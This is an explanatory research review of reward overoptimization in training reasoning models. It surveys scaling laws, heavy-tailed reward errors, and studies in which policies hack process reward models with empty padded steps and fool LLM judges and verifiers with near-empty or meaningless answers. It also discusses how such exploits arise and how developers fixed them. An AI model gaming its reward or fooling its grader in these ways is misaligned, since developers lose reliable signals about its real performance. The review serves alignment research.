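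The first limit comes from the KL budget. Picking the best of $N$ responses costs about $\log N$ nats, so $K$ nats buy a gain of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The formal argument starts from a standard inequality relating averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. For any positive number $t$, the inequality gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

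The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, and they give the policy no information about the quality of any other response. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even if their rewards were known exactly, the policy could do no better than choose the best of them, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

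Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to these limits. A developer could select about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which takes roughly $M$ comparisons and ranks them all. The policy then draws as many relevant responses from the ranked set as its KL budget allows and picks the best. For large budgets, this comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

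If data limits the gain, a developer can't get very far by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. The gain is then proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, so doubling it requires $\log M$ to be four times as large, which means raising $M$ to about its fourth power. For DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs, that would be about 19 quintillion pairs.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For every trained proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 responses per test prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

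The fit to $\log M$ was almost as good, at 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better. For the larger proxies, trained on clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. If $\log M$ is correct, doubling the gain would require squaring the amount of data, which is much less than raising it to the fourth power but still infeasible for most developers. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the fourth-power rule follows more directly from the theory than from the measurements.

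In this experiment, the researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and 8,192 responses correspond to about 8 nats. The theory also predicts a milder result than Gao and colleagues observed. In the simplified model, a policy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons stops improving once it has used all the information in them, but it doesn't get worse. Real reward models produce a decline because they also score responses that the comparisons don't cover, and some of those scores are high.

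An answer check doesn't have this limit, because it provides new information about every response the policy samples. People labeling new responses throughout training would do the same, which is why retraining helps. On this view, training uses up a fixed stock of information about quality, and it matters less whether a network or a program turns that information into a score. That brings the two explanations for the 2025 shift closer together, because new labels cost money throughout a run, while an answer key can score any number of attempts at the same problem for almost nothing.

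### Why low average error is not enough

Building a more accurate reward model may not prevent overoptimization. Accuracy usually means the share of test pairs in which the reward model agrees with the human or gold label. This share is an average over typical responses, but optimization pushes the policy toward untypical ones.

Random noise alone would do limited harm. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy but, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, never falls. They did see it fall, which such noise can't explain, and they attributed most of the decline to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data.

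A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. When heavy-tailed errors are the cause, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy.

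A policy can raise its average proxy score with almost no change in true quality by occasionally producing a response that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose the proxy overrates a response by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$, so that one response in a trillion is overrated by more than 10,000 points. A new policy could give such a response once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 10 points, while its true quality would hardly change. The overrated responses would be a billion times as probable, a log ratio of about 21 nats, but they would make up only a thousandth of the output, so the KL divergence from the original policy would be about 0.02 nats. If the proxy's errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats.

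An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. A test set of a few thousand pairs would almost certainly contain none of the one-in-a-trillion responses, so the reward model could still score well on it.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this problem. Scores from the two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were mostly close to normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but DeepSeek probably saw a different kind of failure.

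A bounded reward makes the failure impossible. An answer check that returns 0 or 1 is bounded, so a wrong answer can score no higher than a correct one. Developers can also squeeze a reward model's scores into a fixed range, so this advantage isn't exclusive to verifiable rewards.

Light-tailed errors are only safe if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that under both conditions, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. They concluded that the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models probably weren't independent. In an example adapted from their paper, the size of the errors depends on quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses (those more than one standard deviation from the mean) exactly right. For the mediocre ones in between, it makes light-tailed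 errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but stricter selection still makes the results worse. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only about 0.34. At that level, mediocre responses with lucky errors outnumber the excellent ones by about 37 to 1.

Several experiments have measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, the researchers compared the proxy's accuracy with regret, which is how far a policy trained on the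 proxy falls short of one trained on the gold reward.

Reward model accuracy had a correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation (the squared correlations). On mathematics prompts, the rank correlation was 0.61 with best-of-n but only 0.15 with PPO, so accuracy on mathematics was almost no help in predicting how PPO training would turn out. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy on the best responses mattered more for PPO, presumably because heavier optimization produces more of them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise assesses a learned reward by the value of the policy it leads to as well as by its prediction error on the original responses.

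A more accurate judge can even train a worse policy, so a developer who picks the most accurate judge may pick the wrong one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two attempts was better. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The researchers trained the two types of judge by different methods, so they couldn't attribute this difference to the reasoning. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

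The same experiments cast some doubt on Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating at around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The larger policy may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause. If the pattern is general, the 2022 curves would underestimate overoptimization in today's much larger policies.

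### Applying the curves to reasoning models

For several reasons, nobody can look up R1-Zero's KL divergence and determine from it whether a reward model would have passed its peak.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases the divergence without any optimization, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behavior and add very little divergence. Their reinforcement learning curves are for PPO, so they may not apply to R1-Zero, which used GRPO.

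Response length matters too, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' divergences. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats for a 200-token summary and 100 nats for a 10,000-token solution. By the end of training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response. A reasoning model might well exceed the illustrative 207 nats while changing less per token than a summarization model does at its peak.

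In many reasoning runs, the recorded divergence also doesn't measure the distance from the starting policy, because developers keep replacing the reference model. On the schedule in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's reference model would have been replaced about 25 times. *FABSVer* (2026), which trained models to solve mathematics problems and check their own solutions, replaced the reference model at steps 273, 546 and 819. Each time, the measured divergence dropped to about zero, although the policy had not changed. The reward then kept rising, to a higher level than in runs with a fixed reference. Adding up the divergences measured between replacements wouldn't give the total distance either, unless the policy kept moving in the way that Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated retraining.

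Other developers dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, explains that these models move far from the initial model during training anyway, so they don't need to be restrained. That is reasonable if an answer check provides the reward. With a fixed reward model, dropping the penalty would remove the only thing that stopped Gao and colleagues' policies before they passed the peak in true reward.

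The gold reward in these studies is also usually a model, and a policy can score highly on it without producing text that readers like. Raychev and colleagues, for example, trained their gold model on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories. Yet when one policy was at its highest gold rating, 94% of the stories in one group of its outputs had the same opening line. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare stories from the two types of judge, the apparent winners won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear preference. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their curves capture the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

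Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Reasoning models in 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in those 2022 experiments.

No one appears to have published a curve of gold reward against total KL divergence for a learned reward over a long reasoning run. Raychev and colleagues tracked the gold ratings of their story-writing policies for about 460 steps, but their surviving KL records were too heavily processed to give a reliable curve. When they varied the strength of the KL constraint, the loosest constraint gave the highest gold rating, so those policies probably hadn't reached the point where moving further from the starting policy lowers the gold rating.

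*Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of task. It tracks a true reward and a proxy based on surface features of the text through 476 steps of reinforcement learning on legal reasoning. The proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The policy scored higher without doing better work, but the run was less than a twentieth as long as R1-Zero's, and the paper plots the rewards by step, not by KL divergence. Because the true reward never rose, there was also no peak to locate. A proxy so weakly related to correct reasoning is useless from the first step, whereas the scaling laws describe reward models that are useful for a time.

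## How did learned rewards fail on problems with known answers?

Since late 2024, several groups have trained policies on learned rewards for problems with known answers and tracked the policies' true accuracy. These experiments are the most direct test of the overoptimization explanation. Some learned rewards failed during the first pass through the data, some failed after a few hundred steps, and others had not failed by the time training ended.

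### Adding up the scores of steps

Three months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learned rewards could improve on an answer check. (The first author is Jiaxuan Gao, not the Leo Gao of the scaling laws.) The experiments used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and measured its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every run included a reward for a correct final answer. Some runs added the score of a process reward model or of an outcome reward model trained to predict whether the answer was right.

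| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + process reward model, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + process reward model with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + process reward model with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + process reward model with both | 31.4% |

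The runs lasted five epochs, or passes through the training problems. For the plain process reward model, the table shows accuracy after the first epoch because it got much worse in later ones.

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it predicted what the answer check already measured. It might still have failed on its own, since every run also included the correct-answer reward, which had five times the weight.

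The process reward model more than halved the policy's accuracy. Solutions became longer and had more and more steps. For example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one policy wrote that it would understand the pattern, establish a formula and plug in the numbers, but did none of these things. The reward model scored each of these statements above 0.9 out of 1. The policy then produced steps consisting of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the response received a total reward of 146.

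Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward for a response with $K$ steps was

$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_k$ is the score of step $k$. Each score is at most 1, but the number of steps can grow. If every extra step scores at least some positive amount $\varepsilon$, then $K$ steps earn at least $\varepsilon K$, which has no upper limit. The five announcements in the example earned 4.78 between them, almost as much as a correct answer. Even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps are worth more than solving the problem. So the reward model doesn't have to mistake an empty step for a good one. It only has to give it more than zero.

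The researchers' method of labeling their training data may have contributed. A larger model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test because the larger model can ignore it and still solve the problem.

Gao, Xu and colleagues first tried normalizing the scores, but this only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second epoch and 12.4% after the fifth. They also tested subtracting a fixed amount per step and dividing the total by the number of steps, but on artificially padded solutions these methods still favored some kinds of padding. They then designed two corrections that capped the total.

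The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

If $\eta = 0.9$, for example, a step that scores 0.97 adds nothing and an empty step that scores 0.12 subtracts 0.78. No step can add to the total, so a response can never earn more than the 5 points for a correct answer, and padding lowers its total.

The second, Delta, replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

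$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step needs no score of its own because the answer check covers it. For the five announcements, which scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the new rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the original score of the first step. The sum always equals the first score because every later score is added once and subtracted once, so it would still be 0.98 after a hundred more steps.

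Delta also changes how much credit each step gets. Reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it, so under the plain sum the first empty step also gets credit for every empty step after it. Under Delta, the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $r_k$ plus the reward for a correct answer, so adding empty steps can't raise the total.

With both corrections, the process reward model did slightly better than the answer check alone. The researchers repeated this comparison on six models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the change in MATH accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. When they sampled their answers at random, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are small given the cost of labeling every step, which supports the cost explanation. Even a process reward model that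 no longer does harm may not be worth having when a program can check the answer.

### How general is the problem with process rewards?

The collapse also occurred with human labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged individual steps, and found that training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately. In their runs, steps that planned a solution scored well, while steps that carried it out could contain mistakes and score badly, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problems.

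They fixed this by scoring each response on its worst step, so that an extra step could never raise the total. With this one change, a policy trained only on the process reward model did about as well as one trained on verifiable rewards, in 30% as many training steps. Adding 10% verifiable rewards produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

This is strong evidence against the view that networks can't supply the main reward for reasoning. It also counts against DeepSeek's claim that process reward models inevitably lead to reward hacking, at least in runs of this length. But Cheng and colleagues found other exploits, including responses with one step or none. A response with fewer steps has fewer chances to receive a low score, so limiting the total doesn't prevent every exploit.

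The labels used to train a reward model also matter. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy that learned to give empty or nonsensical answers because a reward model trained on PRM800K scored them highly. The researchers then trained another reward model by the same method on the same solutions, replacing only the human labels with labels from an unsupervised reward model. The empty answers disappeared. Reward hacking could still occur with the unsupervised model, but it took a different form.

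In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) agree with DeepSeek that process reward models have a clearer advantage in choosing among finished solutions than in reinforcement learning, where their noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

### A bounded reward that also failed

A learned reward can fail even when training doesn't add up its scores. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game itself determines whether the player has succeeded. Choudhury had the starting policy play 10,000 games, calculated how often each recorded action led to success, and trained a process reward model to predict this rate. The policy then learned to prefer actions with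 higher predicted success rates, with each turn treated separately.

In one run, the success rate reached 82%, began to fall after 400 training steps, and ended at 70%, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising. This is overoptimization in the strict sense. It is a clearer example than DeepSeek's plot of a helpfulness reward against programming scores, because the learned reward here was predicting success, the same measure that fell.

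Choudhury suspected that 10,000 games were too few and also trained a reward model on 70,000. The published curve for the larger dataset compares two ways of training the reward model but doesn't plot its reward against success. The paper also lists the same success rates, 73.9% and 85.8% after the first two rounds, for a model it describes as using 10,000 games per round in one place and 70,000 in another. We therefore can't tell how much the extra games delayed the decline.

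In another of Choudhury's experiments, a run with 10,000 games started at 64% success and dropped to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then blended the reward with estimates based on 70,000 games played by a separate, moderately good policy. Training became stable, and success rose to 82% over 700 steps. Either the additional data or the other policy's guidance could have helped.

Choudhury also tried to detect overoptimization without checking the results of games. He trained an ensemble of reward models on different parts of the data. If the policy had been exploiting the quirks of one model, that model's scores should have diverged from the others'. Instead, all the scores rose together, presumably because the models had learned similar errors from similar games. A developer with no access to the true success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

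Training a new reward model on the latest policy's games in each round worked better. Over three rounds, success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The last round added little, much as in the earlier simulations of repeated retraining.

### Correct answers that programs reject

The case for a learned verifier in mathematics is that programs reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how many, using 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each response with the known answer, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

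The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the responses of a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the verifier and the dataset. In one rejected answer, the model had written 45° where the answer key had π/4, which is the same angle. In another, the model had written out a formula that the key gave in a shorter notation.

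The problem grows as models improve, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have more complicated answers. It is also worse outside mathematics. On questions from subjects such as physics and finance, the three programs recognized between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on VerifyBench, a test for verifiers. A popular program called Math-Verify accepted 63% of correct answers, while a 4-billion-parameter language model accepted 99%. But 90% of the answers the language model accepted were correct, compared with 96% for the program.

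### The more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the rejected answers with a hybrid verifier. A program checks each answer first, and a language model checks only the answers the program rejects. They used this verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 problems per step, with no KL penalty.

The hybrid worked well with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that nobody had trained as a verifier. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with the program alone. Training took about a quarter longer with the hybrid, but training longer with the program alone didn't close the gap, evidently because false negatives had limited what the policy learned.

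Running the program before the model doesn't explain why this run avoided reward hacking. An answer earns the reward if either the program or the model accepts it, so a policy that can fool the model earns the reward even when the program rejects its answers. The program only reduces false negatives, by accepting some correct answers that the model would have rejected.

The researchers next fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 examples of verification, which made it a better verifier by the usual measures. On a test set of answers that the program had rejected, the tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

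For about 450 iterations of training with the tuned verifier, the policy's reward matched the judgments of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an oracle. Then the reward rose sharply while the oracle's score fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit meaningless or near-empty answers, which the verifier accepted. The policy's best average score was 55.6, barely better than with the program alone.

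The failure recurred on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, the reward had diverged from the oracle by step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 from training with the program alone. On general science questions, the reward and the oracle diverged after around 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below the model's 36.4% before training. Training with the program alone raised the score to 41.4%.

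The static test had missed the problem because it contained only real attempts at solutions. To find out what such a test leaves out, Huang and colleagues gave verifiers 13 kinds of meaningless answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made the small model more likely to accept some kinds, and for one its acceptance rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

Other trained verifiers worked, so training a verifier doesn't necessarily make it fail. One of them, general-verifier, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, as the failed one did. Training with it on Skywork-OR1 produced a policy that averaged 60.6, nearly two points higher than with the program alone, although the verifier accepted more than a fifth of some kinds of meaningless answer.

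xVerify was the most robust. It is a discriminative verifier, meaning that it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted almost none of the meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version in a further training run, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME competition at step 550, slightly above the 20.4% of the policy trained with the untuned model. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer has more chances to influence the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning, and that training on a simple yes or no makes a verifier more likely to ignore superficial features.

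### Judges that accept empty answers

A much larger judge can fail in the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged, because it had learned to produce near-empty responses, with no reasoning or result, that the judge accepted.

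The researchers then gave ten such responses to a range of judges, using problems from five datasets. On average, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 66.8% of the time. Leading commercial models did so less often, but GPT-4o still accepted them 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model was a better judge than the 7-billion-parameter model by ordinary standards, but it was easier to fool. It scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, compared with 89.1% for the smaller model, and agreed more closely with human graders. Yet the smaller model accepted the empty responses less often, only 12.6% of the time. Language models that judge against a reference answer are therefore not all robust to reward hacking, although DeepSeek's researchers had found one that was.

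Removing the question from the judge's prompt made a surprisingly large difference. When Zhao and colleagues showed the judge only the response and the reference answer, the large model's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. Perhaps a judge that can see the question solves it and gives the response credit for its own solution. Huang and colleagues found the same 72-billion-parameter model hard to fool, probably because they left out the question for models without verification training.

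Their main result is also harder to interpret because their tuned verifier was given the question and the untuned one wasn't. The tuned verifier's weakness may have come partly from its prompt. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because xVerify and general-verifier were also given the question.

Having the judge reason first and then taking a majority vote over five verdicts was not a reliable defense. It reduced the large model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

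More varied training data worked far better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just introduces the work, and labeled it as wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. The judge accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time, although none had appeared in the added data, and its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's. The fix took little work, but the researchers had to know what kind of response the judge would wrongly accept.

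### Predicting which weaknesses a policy will exploit

Huang and colleagues thought that the untuned verifier had survived because their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a meaningless answer only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the exposure:

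$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the meaningless answer, and $f$ is the judge's false positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, an answer that the policy gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

This was tested in 36 main runs of 300 steps each, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with one of seven judges as its only reward. The policy almost never produced the meaningless answers naturally, so they had to be planted by fine-tuning it on them first. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The false positive rate alone would have identified that answer in only six.

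Two of the judges were Huang and colleagues' tuned verifier and its untuned base. On hard problems, policies exploited the tuned verifier in all three runs and the base in one, even though both judges trained the same starting policies. The judges differed in how often they accepted two of the planted answers, which the tuned verifier passed on 63% and 61% of problems and the base on 13% and 37%. A small version of xVerify, which accepted hardly any of the planted answers, was never exploited. So a verifier can go unexploited for reasons other than a weak policy. The comparison is limited, though, because Lyu and colleagues kept the original prompts and the base again didn't see the question.

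Higher accuracy on normal answers did not make the verifier harder to exploit. The tuned verifier judged 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the base verifier, but was exploited more often.

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the base policy solved about 17% of the time, and none on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. GRPO gives a rewarded response more weight when few other responses to the same problem are rewarded. Early in training, an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A judge's mistakes therefore do the most damage on the hard problems that long reasoning runs need.

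### How much do the successful runs prove?

A short run can make a weak judge look safe. Lyu and colleagues' policy gave a meaningless answer of the kinds they tracked in 19 of 174,760 responses when none were planted, or about once every 36 steps at 256 responses per step. The planted answers that took over earned between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so. At one meaningless answer every 36 steps, a policy would need about 10,800 steps to collect 300 rewards, even if the judge accepted every one, and R1-Zero's whole run was roughly that long.

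This is not a forecast, because each reward makes the answer more common, which speeds up the process, and Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy began exploiting its verifier within 450 steps without any planting. But it does mean that the three unplanted control runs, which showed no exploitation in 300 steps, are weak evidence of what would happen in 10,000. The same applies to the successful runs with xVerify and general-verifier, which lasted 550 and 700 steps.

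A discriminative verifier isn't always safe either. Hong and colleagues trained one, VerifyRM, on 58,700 examples. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the response, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. When they used it as a fixed reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the policy's average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. A policy trained with a program checking its answers reached 57.5%.

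One of several differences between VerifyRM and xVerify could matter a great deal under GRPO. xVerify gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a group in which every response passes has no effect on training. VerifyRM gives graded scores, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences between them when it divides by the standard deviation. If four responses score 0.98 and four score 0.99, the second four get an advantage of +1 and the first four −1, as if half had been right and half wrong. Training would keep pushing the policy towards whatever features VerifyRM scores slightly higher, even long after all the answers were correct. Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

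Updating the verifier at every training step prevented the collapse. For each problem, another language model took a response that a program had accepted and rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. The verifier then learned to score the original higher. With these updates, the policy's accuracy reached 58.0%, half a point above the result with the program as the reward. The learned reward had become at least as good as the verifiable one, but only with a steady supply of new labels from a program with an answer key.

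## How much of the shift do cost, clean answers and better base models explain?

Learned rewards can fail badly on mathematics, but developers might have dropped them there even if they never failed. Training a reward model to recognize correct solutions requires solutions marked right or wrong, and the marks usually come from an answer key or a set of tests. DeepSeek labeled the training data for the DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reward models this way. On checkable tasks, a learned reward therefore needs everything a programmed check needs, plus a network. It is only worth using if it trains a clearly better policy, and often it doesn't. This is the best argument that cost explains the shift, because it holds even if reward models are cheap.

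*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for the shift, which is that verifiable rewards remove the need for a separate reward model, lower computing costs and provide a precise signal where solutions are unambiguous. The evidence for a low error rate is much stronger than the evidence for lower costs.

### What a reward model adds to the bill

| | Learned reward | Programmed check |
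|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs, or solutions marked right or wrong | Problems with known answers, or tests for each problem |
| Training | At least one run, and more if the policy outgrows it | None |
| GPU memory | Another network, sometimes as large as the policy | None |
| Work per response | One pass through the network, or a written verdict | Comparing two answers, or running code |
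| Upkeep | New labels and retraining | Repairs to answer keys, parsers and tests |

The memory savings can be large. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) describes four networks in standard RLHF: the policy, the reward model, a reference model for the KL penalty and, optionally, a value model. GRPO removes the value model, and a programmed check replaces the reward model. Some training methods, including DAPO, also drop the KL penalty and therefore the reference model, leaving only the policy.

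The saving is only part of the reason for omitting the penalty. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture based on his textbook, Lambert says that training on single-turn mathematics usually omits it because verifiable rewards resist overoptimization. He adds that the penalty is coming back in long runs that train models to act as agents, where it helps keep training stable.

An ordinary reward model adds little computing time. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 needed 5 to 14 times as much compute to generate responses as to train on them. A training update takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass a reward model needs, so a reward model as large as the policy would add about 2% to 6% to the total compute. A verifier that writes out its reasoning takes more computing time. Huang and colleagues' verifier increased training time by a quarter, but even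 that would have added only about $50,000 to R1-Zero's rental bill.

Labels don't seem to have been the obstacle either, at least for DeepSeek. It used a language model to label its helpfulness pairs, and its 32-billion-parameter run on rule-based rewards sampled more than 30 times as many responses as those pairs contained.

Verifiable rewards also require compute and labor. Lambert lists seven projects that had a model attempt every problem several times before training, to keep the problems it solved about 20% to 80% of the time. At eight attempts each, filtering the 129,000 problems in the expanded Open-Reasoner-Zero collection would take about a million responses. For code, someone also has to write test suites or build a system that does.

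These figures exclude engineers' time, which may well have mattered more than the GPUs. Published prices for preference labels and test suites are also hard to find, so the comparison is incomplete. But the known costs are too small to explain why a company would give up a reward that worked.

### Cheap signals and clean signals

A signal is clean if the score rarely disagrees with the truth. Suppose a policy solves a share $q$ of its problems, and the verifier rejects a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. The average reward is

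$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f = f + (1-m-f)\,q$$

If $m$ and $f$ stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the average reward rises only when the policy solves more problems, so the errors slow learning without changing its direction. With $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.05$, an improvement in accuracy raises the reward by only three-quarters as much as it would with a perfect verifier. When the policy solves about half its problems, it would need roughly 1.7 times as many responses to learn equally reliably. The cost explanation depends on noise of this kind, which a developer can overcome by paying for more samples.

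Overoptimization occurs when the policy can change $f$. In this example, a policy that solves half its problems gets an average reward of 0.425. If it found a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, it could stop solving problems and get 0.6. More samples would then do harm by helping the policy find such answers.

Even harmless noise limits how long training remains useful. Suppose a policy solves 95% of its problems, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. Of every 1,000 responses, the verifier rejects 50 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. Almost two-thirds of the rejected responses are correct, so the policy can learn little from a rejection. A developer who says that learned rewards can't support long training runs could mean either this noise or reward hacking. Lambert combines the two when he explains why reinforcement learning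 works now. He says that mathematics and code give unambiguous rewards, which avoids the reward hacking seen in RLHF.

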